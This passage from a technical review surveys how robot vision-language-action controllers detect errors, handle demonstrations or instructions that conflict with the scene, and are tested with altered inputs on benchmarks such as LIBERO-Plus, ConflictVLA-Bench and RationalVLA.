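*AED* (Yeh, Hung and colleagues, 2024) checks the rollout instead of the cue. In adaptable error detection, the problem it addresses, a robot receives a few demonstrations in a new environment, and a detector monitors whether the robot's behaviour departs from them. Errors include closing the wrong drawer or putting a mug in the wrong bowl, which may look like good movements to anyone who has not watched the demonstrations.

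The benchmark has seven simulated tasks, six in homes or offices and one in a factory. There are 322 base environments for training and 153 new ones for testing, with different objects and, in the indoor tasks, different walls and floors. To create failures for training, Yeh and colleagues ran an optimal controller in the base environments and intervened at a critical moment, such as the grasp, so they knew which frames came before and after the error. In the new environments, the controllers failed without intervention. Three controllers each made 20 attempts in every new environment, or 3,060 attempts per controller.

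Their detector, PrObe (Pattern Observer), uses features from the controller's encoder. It scales each feature vector to length one, keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies it by a learned weight between 0 and 1. These steps are meant to reduce the effect of new backgrounds and objects. A recurrent network then processes the result over time, and PrObe combines its output with the controller's summary of the demonstrations to estimate the probability of an error at each frame.

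Training uses the frame labels directly and adds a penalty that keeps most pattern features small. A third loss separates normal frames from error frames within a failed rollout. For the outputs $a$, $p$ and $n$ of a chosen frame, a frame with the same label and a frame with the other label, the loss for one such set is

$$\max\big(\lVert a-p\rVert - \lVert a-n\rVert + m_t,\; 0\big), \qquad m_t = m\,\big(1-\alpha(d_{ap}-d_{an})\big)$$

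where $d_{ap}$ and $d_{an}$ are the distances in time from the chosen frame, and $m$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the required margin is 0.4 if the frame with the same label is eight frames away and the other is two frames away. If the distances are reversed, it is 1.6. The margin is smaller in the first case because neighbouring frames look alike even when an error begins between them.

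Unlike the uncertainty scores in the previous sections, PrObe learns from failures. Yeh and colleagues compared it with four other detectors on 21 combinations of task and controller, and it had the highest AUROC in 15. The table shows results for three of the detectors on NaiveDC, a controller that, like PETNet, uses only the first and last frames of each demonstration.

| Task | Success rate of the controller | One-class detector | Detector without demonstrations | PrObe |
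|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 91% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Press a button | 52% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Put a mug in a bowl | 55% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Move a glass of water | 42% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Organise a table | 12% | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Return an object to its box | 9% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Pack a product in a factory | 45% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The one-class detector trains only on successful rollouts. Its OOD score measures how far the current frame's features are from the average of the demonstration frames. Its AUROC was below 0.5 for five of the seven tasks with NaiveDC and in at least nine of all 21 combinations. Yeh and colleagues explain that new backgrounds and objects give even normal frames high OOD scores.

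This explains an AUROC close to 0.5, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that failures tend to score lower than successes. One possible reason is that a rollout counts as flagged if any of its frames exceeds the alarm level. A successful robot passes through many positions, some far from the average demonstration frame, while a robot that stalls halfway may stay close to the average throughout. Nobody has tested this explanation on the benchmark.

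The detector without demonstrations receives only the rollout, but it was the best of the five in four combinations. Many failures, such as a dropped object, are visible without knowing the task. The AUROC for each task combines these failures with attempts on the wrong object, so it does not show how well PrObe detects wrong-object attempts, where comparison with the demonstration matters most. It also does not measure timing, because an alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as correct. In one failure, a mug fell off the table and the rollout ended six frames later, before PrObe's estimate had risen enough to trigger an alarm.

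### Clumsy demonstrations

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues tested clumsy demonstrations of the button task, in which the arm missed the button and pressed it on the second try. The robot received five demonstrations, of which none, two or all were clumsy. With all five clumsy instead of none, the success rates of the three controllers fell from 51.9% to 51.7%, from 80.6% to 77.2% and from 75.6% to 69.7%. Each rate comes from 360 attempts, so even the largest drop could be partly due to chance. The controllers evidently still recognised the task in most cases.

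The detectors' score in this test is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and AUPRC averages it over alarm thresholds that catch different shares of the failures. With clumsy demonstrations, PrObe's AUPRC rose slightly for all three controllers, including from 0.751 to 0.775 for the controller whose success fell most.

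AUPRC depends on how common failures are, so its rise does not show that PrObe copes well with clumsy demonstrations. This controller's failure rate rose from 24.4% to 30.3%, which alone would raise a detector's precision from 0.75 to about 0.80 if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. PrObe's smaller gain suggests that the clumsy demonstrations made it slightly worse. The experiment also does not answer PETNet's question, because none of the detectors scored the demonstrations themselves.

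A detector that compares the rollout with the demonstration relies on the demonstration showing the intended task. If the user supplies a video of another task and the robot performs that task well, the rollout matches the demonstration and PrObe should report no error.

### Controllers that follow the wrong demonstration

Earlier controllers often made too little use of the demonstration for a wrong one to matter. In *One-shot Visual Imitation via Attributed Waypoints and Demonstration Augmentation*, Chang and Gupta (2023) showed a controller that had learned to close a window a demonstration of opening one. It tried to close the window, which was already closed. In another test, a robot had to pick up one of four objects, in combinations of object and bin that it had not practised, and reached the right object in 12% of trials. When a perfect controller took only the first step towards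 that object, the rate rose to 58%. A first step towards a wrong object raised the rate of reaching that one from 27% to 50%. The controller relied more on its own recent movements than on the demonstration, so even a clear demonstration did not prevent it from choosing the wrong object.

More recent controllers train on data in which the scene alone does not reveal the task. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2026) test robots in scenes that allow several tasks, so only the demonstration identifies the right one. Their best controller also learns to predict where the gripper will move in the image. It succeeded in 54.1% of attempts at unseen simulated tasks, compared with 16.3% for an earlier controller with a similar design.

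Even a clear recording does not show which of its features the robot should copy. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple*, call this prompt ambiguity. They resolve it by specifying that the robot should copy the type of action, the choice of object, the order of steps and the way of grasping, and ignore the object's exact position, the demonstrator's style and the background. They then pair each human video with robot recordings from slightly different scenes.

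Without this pairing, the robot's success rate fell from 80% to 51% when the target was not where the video showed it, because the robot went there anyway. With the pairing, the rate fell only from 81% to 79%. Grasping was harder to learn. The robot copied the demonstrated grasp in 82% of trials when its training data showed the same object held in different ways, but in 49% when each object always appeared with one grasp. A demonstration can therefore identify the task for one controller and not for another, depending on what each has learned to copy. Li and colleagues allow only one instance of the target object in each scene, so their results do not cover a table with two matching cups.

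A controller that follows demonstrations closely also follows wrong ones. In *Any2Act*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on 1.2 million real robot recordings. The controller receives a written instruction and a demonstration, but training sometimes omits the instruction so that the controller relies mainly on the demonstration. In November 2026 they reported a test on six tasks with a real robot. Each task had 50 trials in which the demonstration matched the instruction and 50 in which it conflicted with the instruction, for example by showing another object or a different order of steps.

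With matching demonstrations, the robot completed the instructed task in 67.3% of trials and followed the instructed order in 96.3%. With conflicting demonstrations, these rates fell to 23.7% and 43.3%. When the task was to put an apple, a pumpkin and a gourd into a pot, the robot followed the instructed order in 96% of trials with the matching demonstration and in 14% with the conflicting one. It still put everything in the pot in 24% of trials with the conflicting demonstration, so some trials counted as successes although the order was wrong. The success rate alone therefore understates how often the conflicting demonstration changed the robot's behaviour.

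Ren and colleagues also compared predicted actions with recordings of six tasks. A demonstration of another task raised the average error per arm joint from 0.034 to 0.054 radians, while five different demonstrations of the right task gave almost equal errors. This error can't be used as an alarm because calculating it requires a recording of the correct actions. It also varies too much between tasks, since it was 0.062 radians for packing with the right demonstration and only 0.030 for throwing away rubbish with the wrong one.

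No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured a controller's uncertainty on demonstrations of the wrong task. Most of the scores described so far would probably stay low. A clear video of a familiar task is neither ambiguous nor unlike the training data, and several copies of a controller that all follow it would agree. Any2Act already computes one quantity that might help. To find its place in the demonstration, it compares the robot's current camera views with each step $s$ of the demonstration:

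$$c_t(s) = \sum_v w_v\,\big(1-\cos(f(o_t^v),\, f(d_s^v))\big)$$

Here $o_t^v$ and $d_s^v$ are the images from camera $v$ in the rollout and the demonstration, $f$ computes their features and $w_v$ is the camera's weight. If this cost is high for every step, the demonstration may come from a different scene. Ren and colleagues do not test this use of the cost, which would probably miss a demonstration that shows the right objects in the wrong order.

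Another option would be to predict actions from the instruction with and without the demonstration, and to raise an alarm if the predictions differ strongly. This would cause false alarms when the demonstration is most useful, because it then adds something the instruction leaves open, such as an unusual grasp, and the predictions should differ.

To test such a score, Huang and colleagues propose keeping the scene and the instruction fixed and giving the robot the correct demonstration, no demonstration, or a demonstration of another task that is possible in the same scene. The trials without a demonstration are important because even a correct one does not always help. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot and succeeded in 22.9% of 340 episodes without a demonstration. It succeeded in 17.9% with a demonstration in images and 12.9%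 with one in text, possibly because imprecise movement, and not misunderstanding of the task, limited its success. A score that rose with failure in such an experiment could reflect imprecise movement rather than an incorrect demonstration.

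## Instructions that contradict the scene

Just as a demonstration can mismatch the scene, so can the instruction given to a VLA. The instruction may name an object that is not on the table, or describe a bowl as left of the plate when it is on the right. It may also combine two incompatible goals or specify a physically impossible action. In all these cases, a reliable robot should stop or ask the user. In the Any2Act experiments, the robot often followed a conflicting demonstration, whereas VLAs tend to ignore a conflicting instruction and do the task they were trained to do in that scene.

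### Completing the original task anyway

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark called ICBench from 30 LIBERO tasks by changing a few words of each instruction but not the scene. Some changes give a false attribute to the object ("pick up the white bowl" when there is no white bowl), the destination, or both. Others replace a spatial relation, as in "put the wine bottle under the cabinet", where the bottle cannot go. A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the original task, so a high success rate suggests that the robot is ignoring the changed words.

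With the normal instructions, $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT completed between 95.8% and 98.8% of rollouts, depending on the task group. With contradictory instructions, they still completed at least 90% in 31 of the 36 combinations of controller, task group and type of change. The lowest rate was 76.4%, for $\pi_0$ with altered spatial relations.

Some of these successes are not clearly errors. If there is only one plate and the user calls it black by mistake, the user may still want the bowl on it. This explanation is less plausible for the spatial changes, since a bottle on top of the cabinet is not under it.

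Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the controllers more responsive to instructions without retraining them. A VLA's network weights each part of its input by an amount called attention, and some parts receive a lot of it whatever they mean. For two of the controllers, the method moves 40% of the attention from such parts of the text to the other words, while $\pi_0$ gets a different version. When the instructions for LIBERO-Goal tasks had altered spatial relations, completion of the original task fell from 76.4% to 36.4% for $\pi_0$ and from 90.2% to 58.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but rose from 93.6% to 96.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$. With valid instructions, average success changed by at most 1.5 points.

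On a real arm, the modified $\pi_0$ hovered over the scene or closed its gripper on nothing. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the controller detected the contradiction between the instruction and the scene. But a robot that closes its gripper on nothing may still be attempting the task badly.

### Pairing each conflict with a valid task

Hou, Wu and Chang (September 2026) designed *ConflictVLA-Bench* to separate these two explanations. They call it failed persistence when a robot keeps pursuing an invalid goal and fails only because it executes the movement badly. The benchmark contains 1,413 conflicts in four families, built from LIBERO tasks. The last column gives the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the original goal despite the conflict, averaged over eight controllers.

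| Source of the conflict | Invented example | Original goal completed |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts itself | "Open the drawer and keep it closed" | 69.9% |
| An object is absent | "Put the bowl on the tray", with no tray in the scene | 64.3% |
| A spatial relation is false | "Pick up the bowl left of the plate", when it is on the right | 51.0% |
| The action is physically impossible | "Put the cabinet in the bowl" | 46.6% |

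Within each family, tasks have one or several steps and conflicts have one or several causes. Each conflict is paired with the original valid task, which the same controller attempts from the same starting state. With five starting states and two forms of prompt, each controller performs 14,530 rollouts.

To study failures, Hou and colleagues keep only the pairs in which the valid rollout succeeded. In these pairs the controller can do the task, so a failure in the conflict rollout is less likely to reflect a general lack of skill. They then use three measures to compare the movements in the two rollouts.

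The target approach ratio measures how much closer the robot's hand came to the original object in the conflict rollout, relative to the valid one. Suppose the hand starts 40 cm from a bowl. If it comes within 2 cm in the valid rollout and within 10 cm in the conflict rollout, the ratio is 30/38, or 0.79. A robot that never moves scores 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

Trajectory similarity compares the paths of the hand. An algorithm first matches points on the two paths, allowing for differences in speed. If $\bar d$ is the average distance between matched points, the similarity is

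$$\mathrm{TS} = e^{-\bar d / 10\,\text{cm}}$$

which gives 0.82 for a distance of 2 cm and 0.37 for 10 cm. Hou and colleagues calculate it for the whole rollout and for the first 20 actions alone.

Action suppression is the fraction by which the motion commands shrink on average. It is 0 if the robot moves as vigorously as in the valid rollout and 1 if it stops completely.

The table shows the results with the standard prompt. The last two columns cover only failed conflict rollouts whose valid partner succeeded.

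| Controller | Valid task completed | Original goal completed under conflict | Drop in points | Target approach ratio | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 56.2 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 38.6 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.1% | 57.6% | 35.5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 29.9 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 29.0 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
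| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 27.1 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 24.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.5% | 77.2% | 17.3 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

OpenVLA completed the original goal in only 22.5% of conflicts, the lowest rate of any controller, but most of its failures were not refusals. In those failures, the hand still covered on average 69% of the usual approach to the original object, and the controller's commands shrank by only 37%. The failures vary widely, though for every controller at least a quarter of them had an approach ratio of about 0.9 or more. At the other extreme, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original goal in 93.8% of rollouts with a self-contradictory instruction, compared with 95.0% of their valid partners.

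The similarity of the first 20 actions is weaker evidence. It averaged between 0.65 and 0.85 in the failures, which Hou and colleagues treat as a sign of persistence, but both rollouts start from the same position and the hand cannot travel far in 20 actions. If the hand moves 10 cm in a straight line at constant speed in the valid rollout, a robot that stays still would be 5 cm away from it on average, giving a similarity of about 0.61.

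The approach ratio does not have this problem, but it has two others. In a task with several steps, only a later step may be impossible, so a robot that approaches the object for the first step is doing something the user asked for. Also, some conflicting instructions name a different object from the original task. A robot that tries to obey may go to that object instead, which lowers the ratio even though the robot has not stopped. Action suppression helps here, and it averaged only 0.11 to 0.13 in each of the four families.

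Hou and colleagues then added a prompt asking the controller to check the task's premises and hold back if it found a conflict. No controller changed in the intended direction on both similarity measures, the approach ratio and action suppression. For $\pi_0$-FAST, completion of the original goal under conflict fell by 20.8 points, but completion of valid tasks fell by 38.8. This narrowed the gap from 38.6 points to 20.6, so the controller distinguished valid tasks from invalid ones less well. OpenVLA had the same problem, with falls of 5.4 and 20.2 points. One plausible reason is that these controllers were trained on short commands, so a long preamble is itself an unfamiliar input.

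All these measures describe the robot's behaviour. Hou and colleagues did not compute an uncertainty score, so a robot that carried on could still have had a high one. How likely that is depends on how much the instruction affects the controller's predictions.

### Why the instruction has so little influence

In many robot datasets, the scene reveals the task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA to act from images alone. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, the version trained with instructions succeeded in 97.4% of rollouts and the image-only version in 9.8%, about what it would score by choosing one of the ten tasks at random and executing it perfectly.

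Lian and colleagues explain the difference with a bound from information theory. For an instruction $\ell$, an action $a$ and an image $v$,

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image provides. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If each scene has a single task, the right side is 0, so using the instruction does not help the controller fit the training data. If one scene has ten equally likely tasks, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

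The RoboCasa result shows that the instructions were hardly necessary for those tasks, but not that the controller trained with instructions ignored them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, came closer to testing this by removing the instruction from controllers that had trained with it. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 94.2% to 18.5% for $\pi_0$. The controllers evidently differ in how much they need the instruction, though part of the drop may be because a missing instruction is also unfamiliar. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a controller that made almost the same movement when given a meaningless string of letters as when given the proper instruction.

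Fang and colleagues also created LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. Its instructions are new but feasible, so they contradict the controller's training rather than the scene. The benchmark tests whether the robot follows the instruction or repeats the trained task. On average, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the instructed task in 13.2% of rollouts and the trained one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%.

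Lack of skill explains only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the trained task required from one group of tasks but kept the new instructions, average success across three controllers rose from 20% to 40%.

### What a disagreement score can detect

Suppose a controller ignores its instruction completely. For any two instructions $\ell$ and $\ell'$, its distribution over actions is then the same:

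$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \ell')$$

A score computed from these actions cannot depend on the instruction either, so it cannot detect a wrong one. If every model in an ensemble ignores the instruction, the models disagree equally for "pick up the black bowl" and "pick up the white bowl", and the AUROC for telling the two apart is 0.5.

Real controllers are at least partly sensitive to instructions, since ConflictVLA-Bench reports drops of 17 to 56 points. A disagreement score might therefore rise for some conflicts. But it would be least likely to rise where the instruction has the least influence, and there the robot is also most likely to complete the original task undisturbed.

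Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested whether VFD, their measure of disagreement between trained models, responds to a change in the instruction alone. They used five versions of each of the ten LIBERO-Long instructions, starting with the original and altering the wording more each time. For example, "put both moka pots on the stove" becomes "set both coffee pots on the stove" in the fourth version and "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop" in the fifth. They measured the uncertainty and success rate of a fine-tuned SmolVLA on each version. Of the scores they compared, VFD rose most consistently as success fell. They describe this as a trend and give no correlation coefficient.

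The result shows that VFD responds to language. However, the altered instructions still describe valid tasks, so the test covers unfamiliar wording rather than contradiction. A few are also less precise than the originals. One replaces "the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce" with "the soup cans", which may make the instruction ambiguous.

Controllers can be more sensitive to an instruction's wording than to its meaning. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a severe loss of success on LIBERO-Goal when only the phrasing of the instruction changed. On the same tasks in ICBench, OpenVLA-OFT still had a success rate of 90% to 98% with instructions that contradicted the scene. An uncertainty score could therefore be high for a harmless synonym and low for an impossible request in familiar words.

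The paired design of Hou and colleagues could directly test whether the score responds to the contradiction or only to unfamiliar wording. Both rollouts in a pair start from the same image, so any difference between their first scores comes from the instruction. The test would need a third instruction, a valid rewording about as unfamiliar as the contradictory one. If the score rose equally for both, it would be measuring unfamiliar wording rather than contradiction.

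Another possible signal is the change in the predicted action when the instruction is removed. Fang and colleagues already compute this difference in order to amplify it. With $a_\ell$ for the action predicted with the instruction and $a_\varnothing$ for the one predicted without it, the robot executes

$$a = a_\varnothing + \omega\,(a_\ell - a_\varnothing)$$

For $\pi_{0.5}$, $\omega$ is 1.5, so if the instruction shifts the planned position by 2 cm, the robot shifts it by 3 cm. With a separately trained image-only controller supplying $a_\varnothing$, success on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the time per prediction rose from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

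Used as an alarm, a small difference would show that the instruction is having no effect, but not that it contradicts the scene, because the difference is also small when the scene allows only one task and the user requests that task. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Language Matter?* that the instruction's influence is concentrated in certain steps of a task, so a comparison at the wrong step could miss that influence.

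*ProGAL-VLA* (2026) proposes using the entropy of the controller's attention to detect ambiguous requests, such as "pick up the block" when there are several blocks. Such a request could spread attention over all the blocks, raising the entropy. If the requested object is absent, the entropy might stay low, because attention could settle on the nearest substitute.

### Training a controller to refuse

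Some researchers train the controller to reject impossible requests by including them in the training data, instead of computing a score afterwards. For *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 14,000 defective instructions for CALVIN, a simulated desk with blocks and a drawer. The instructions refer to absent colours, shapes or objects, call for impossible or unsafe movements, or have nothing to do with the scene. RationalVLA's language model learns to answer each instruction with a sentence and one of two special markers. The marker for acting passes a representation of the task to a second network, which moves the arm, while the marker for rejecting passes only zeros, which halts the arm.

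Each test begins with a defective instruction, followed by up to five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The defective instruction does not count towards the result, but a wrong response to it can cause later tasks to fail. In one rollout, the controller RoboFlamingo received a request involving an orange block that did not exist. It put the red block in the cabinet instead, so it could not complete the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

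Song and colleagues also ran the valid tasks without a defective instruction beforehand, which allows an estimate of how much such an instruction harms performance on them. In one system, GPT-4o decides whether to pass an instruction to 3D Diffuser Actor, a controller without a large language model.

| System | First valid task completed, no defective instruction | First valid task completed, after a defective instruction | Average tasks completed of five, without and with |
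|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 65.2% | 43.7% | 1.42 and 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo | 62.0% | 46.0% | 1.25 and 1.18 |
| GPT-4o with 3D Diffuser Actor | 65.2% | 64.3% | 1.42 and 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 2.48 and 2.26 |

RationalVLA performs best overall, but on the first task it loses 6.6 points after a defective instruction, while the system with GPT-4o loses 0.9. That system's 65.2% figure is the result of 3D Diffuser Actor alone, so the 0.9 points include any valid instructions that GPT-4o wrongly rejected. By this comparison, a separate check by a general model protected the robot at least as well as training the controller to refuse. Much of RationalVLA's advantage comes from handling reworded valid instructions better.

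When the wording was familiar and no instruction was defective, RationalVLA completed 3.53 tasks on average and 3D Diffuser Actor completed 3.35. These results give no sign that learning to refuse harmed ordinary performance. But RationalVLA also has a large language model, which 3D Diffuser Actor lacks, and the benefits of that model could hide any harm. Comparing RationalVLA with a copy trained without the defective instructions would isolate the effect of learning to refuse.

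In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a controller called IVA to detect a false premise in an instruction, explain the problem in words and suggest an alternative. Their project page, *IVA*, reports that on nine simulated tasks the controller detected every request for a plausible but absent object and 97.78% of absurd requests such as "open the top elephant". Training included both kinds of request, so these rates may not carry over to other kinds of conflict.

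On valid instructions, IVA's reported success rate was 42.67% ± 8.34 points, and the baseline's was 38.67% ± 8.55 points. The difference is 4 points, with an uncertainty of about 12 points if the two errors are independent. The experiment therefore does not establish that IVA improves on the baseline, and IVA could be several points worse.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can be a problem if most instructions are valid. Suppose 10 of 1,000 instructions are impossible, and a robot rejects all 10 but also 2% of the others. It then rejects about 20 valid instructions, twice the number of impossible ones.

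Refusing is harder still if the robot cannot see the whole scene at once. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies robots that search a building for an object that may not exist. Simply adding a "not found" action could make such a robot give up too early. A robot arm faces a similar difficulty when the cup it is looking for is in a closed cupboard.

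## Synthesised demonstrations and altered inputs

Unclear demonstrations and impossible instructions are rare in robot datasets, so researchers often make them by altering good ones. They then know what they changed and can check whether a score responds to it. But an alteration may also change something they did not mean to test. For example, a cue with the objects erased shows no task, but it also looks unlike every training image.

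### PETNet's four synthesised cues

Matsushima and colleagues made four kinds of cue meant to show no task and gave them to PETNet's trained task embedding network. The average standard deviation was larger for all four than for ordinary cues. The researchers plot the averages and call the difference obvious, but don't state the numbers.

The table sets out what each alteration probably does to the first and last frames, the only ones that the network receives.

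| Synthesised cue | Task information removed | What the two frames show |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays still | Which of the two objects is the target | Two almost identical images, with no object moved to the goal area |
| The arm moves at random | Which of the two objects is the target | Both objects usually near their starting places, and the arm in an unusual final pose |
| There are no objects | The target and the appearance of both objects | Only the table and the arm |
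| Random squares hide the scene | Whatever the squares happen to cover | Sharp-edged patches that occur in no ordinary cue |

Only the final positions of the arm and the objects matter in a random movement. The movement could accidentally push an object into the goal area, which would make the cue look like a clear demonstration. This should be rare, since random commands almost never succeed on this benchmark. Squares that miss the target and the goal area can also leave the task visible.

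The cues remove different amounts of information. If the arm doesn't move, the first frame still shows both objects, so only two tasks are possible and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the table is empty, the cue could belong to any of the 769 tasks used for training and validation, so the uncertainty is about 9.6 bits if all are equally likely. A good measure of task uncertainty should be higher for the empty table than for the motionless arm. Matsushima and colleagues compare each kind of cue only with ordinary ones, which is a weaker test.

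A score can also average higher for altered cues than for ordinary ones without separating the two groups well. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for every ordinary cue and for 90 of 100 altered cues, and 1.2 for the other ten. The average for the altered cues is then 0.3, which is 50% higher than for the ordinary ones, but the AUROC is only 0.55.

Matsushima and colleagues report no success rates for the synthesised cues. If PETNet normally chose the right object every time and then had to choose one of the two at random, its success rate would fall from 72.5% to about 36%. Running the robot with these cues would have shown whether they lower the success rate this much, and whether the cues with the highest variance lower it most.

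### Why these cues are easy to detect

A detector could flag most of these cues without any knowledge of tasks. If the arm stays still, the first and last frames are almost identical, whereas in an ordinary cue the arm and an object have moved. Counting table-coloured pixels would identify the scenes without objects, and searching for long straight edges would find many of the squares. Random movements are harder to detect, but they often leave the arm in a pose that no demonstration ends in. Matsushima and colleagues do not compare PETNet with such a simple detector, so it is unclear whether the variance offers any advantage over one.

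As with the highest-variance demonstrations in the original dataset, either the strange image or the missing task could explain the variance. To find out which, an experimenter needs cues that look strange but still identify the task, and cues that look ordinary but do not identify it.

The experimenter can make strange but clear cues easily, by putting the same number of squares over empty parts of the table or changing the table's texture. The experimenter can also swap the first and last frames, so that the target starts in the goal area and ends outside it. The network has never received the frames in this order, but a person can still tell which object moved. If the variance measures only task uncertainty, it should stay low for all these cues as long as the robot still chooses the right object. If the robot starts choosing the wrong one, a high variance is a justified warning, so the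 experiment also has to record whether the robot succeeds.

An experimenter could make cues that look ordinary but don't show a clear task. The arm could push both objects into the goal area in the usual way, or the recording could stop just before the arm touches either object. The experimenter could also combine the first frame of one demonstration with the last frame of another that uses different objects, so that each frame is familiar but no single task could have produced both.

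A clear cue for the wrong task also looks ordinary, but its variance should be low because it does identify a task. The failure rate on such cues would measure the harm that remains even if the variance captures task uncertainty perfectly.

### Altering one part of a simulated task

Researchers have built large sets of altered tasks for controllers that take written instructions. These sets are based on LIBERO, a benchmark whose test tasks differ from its training tasks only by barely visible changes in object positions. A controller can therefore score well on LIBERO by repeating memorised movements.

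*LIBERO-PRO* describes a task by its instruction, its success condition and its scene, which consists of a background, a set of objects and their starting positions. Object alterations change the objects' colour, texture or size but not their positions, while position alterations move the same objects. Wording alterations rephrase the instruction, and environment alterations change the background or the lighting. Only task alterations change the goal, for example by choosing another target.

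The formal definition of a task alteration keeps the old instruction and changes only the success condition. Taken literally, this would penalise the robot for doing what the instruction asks. The description mentions redesigned tasks with new objects and goals, so the instruction presumably changes too. If so, a higher score on an altered task may be due to the new words, the new objects or both. Experimenters can combine all the alterations except task changes, because adding a task change might make the combined task impossible.

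Moving an object by increasing distances gives a finer test. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero once the object moved more than 0.2 units, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. A score that predicts failure should therefore rise at a larger distance for $\pi_{0.5}$ than for the other two, whereas a score that measures only how much the image has changed would rise at the same distance for all three.

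Studies that use this benchmark run different numbers of rollouts. The original experiments ran 50 per task, or 500 for each group of ten tasks under each alteration. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows a released protocol with 20 per task, or 200 per group. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 independent rollouts and 3.5 with 200, so small differences in success rate between papers mean little.

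*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters seven factors, divided into 21 kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of two controllers in its first experiments. Without alterations, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts and $\pi_0$ in 94.2%.

| Factor | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position or direction of the third-person camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
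| Robot | The arm's starting joint angles | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Language | Extra words, descriptions in place of names, or more indirect phrasing | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | Texture of the room or the work surface | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout | Additional objects, or a moved or rotated target | 77.1% | 70.4% |

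The goal stays the same throughout. When Fei and colleagues move a target, they preserve any relation the instruction relies on so that they don't accidentally make the instruction contradictory. For example, a bowl described as next to the cookie box stays next to it.

The finished benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 and removed many that all or most of the tested controllers could solve. They sorted the rest into five difficulty levels by how many of four controllers succeeded. The levels partly reflect luck, so they are an imperfect standard for judging an uncertainty score. If each controller has a 70% chance of completing a task and tries it once, all four succeed 24% of the time, exactly three 41% of the time and exactly two 26% of the time, so equally difficult tasks would end up in different levels.

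Whether an altered input is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes. Some had moved cameras, at angles slightly different from those in the test, but none had altered starting positions of the arm. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with altered starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

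Newer controllers handle many of these alterations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% on the whole benchmark and 96.2% with altered starting positions. The best of ten controllers in 2025 reached 46.2% with altered starting positions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on the whole benchmark for a controller trained only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. An alarm for every altered starting position would have correctly predicted failure more than half the time for each of the 2025 controllers, but it would nearly always be false for ΔWAM.

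Fei and colleagues also combined alterations in pairs and ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times in each condition. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without alterations, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of the two, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure, the compositionality gap, is a covariance that simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

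The gap is zero if each alteration reduces success by the same factor whether or not the other is present. For example, if one alteration lowers success from 100% to 80% and the other lowers it from 100% to 60%, independent effects would give 48% with both. An observed rate of 40% would give a gap of about −0.01. Fei and colleagues consistently found negative gaps, so two alterations together reduced success more than their separate effects predict. A score that works on single alterations therefore needs a separate test on combinations.

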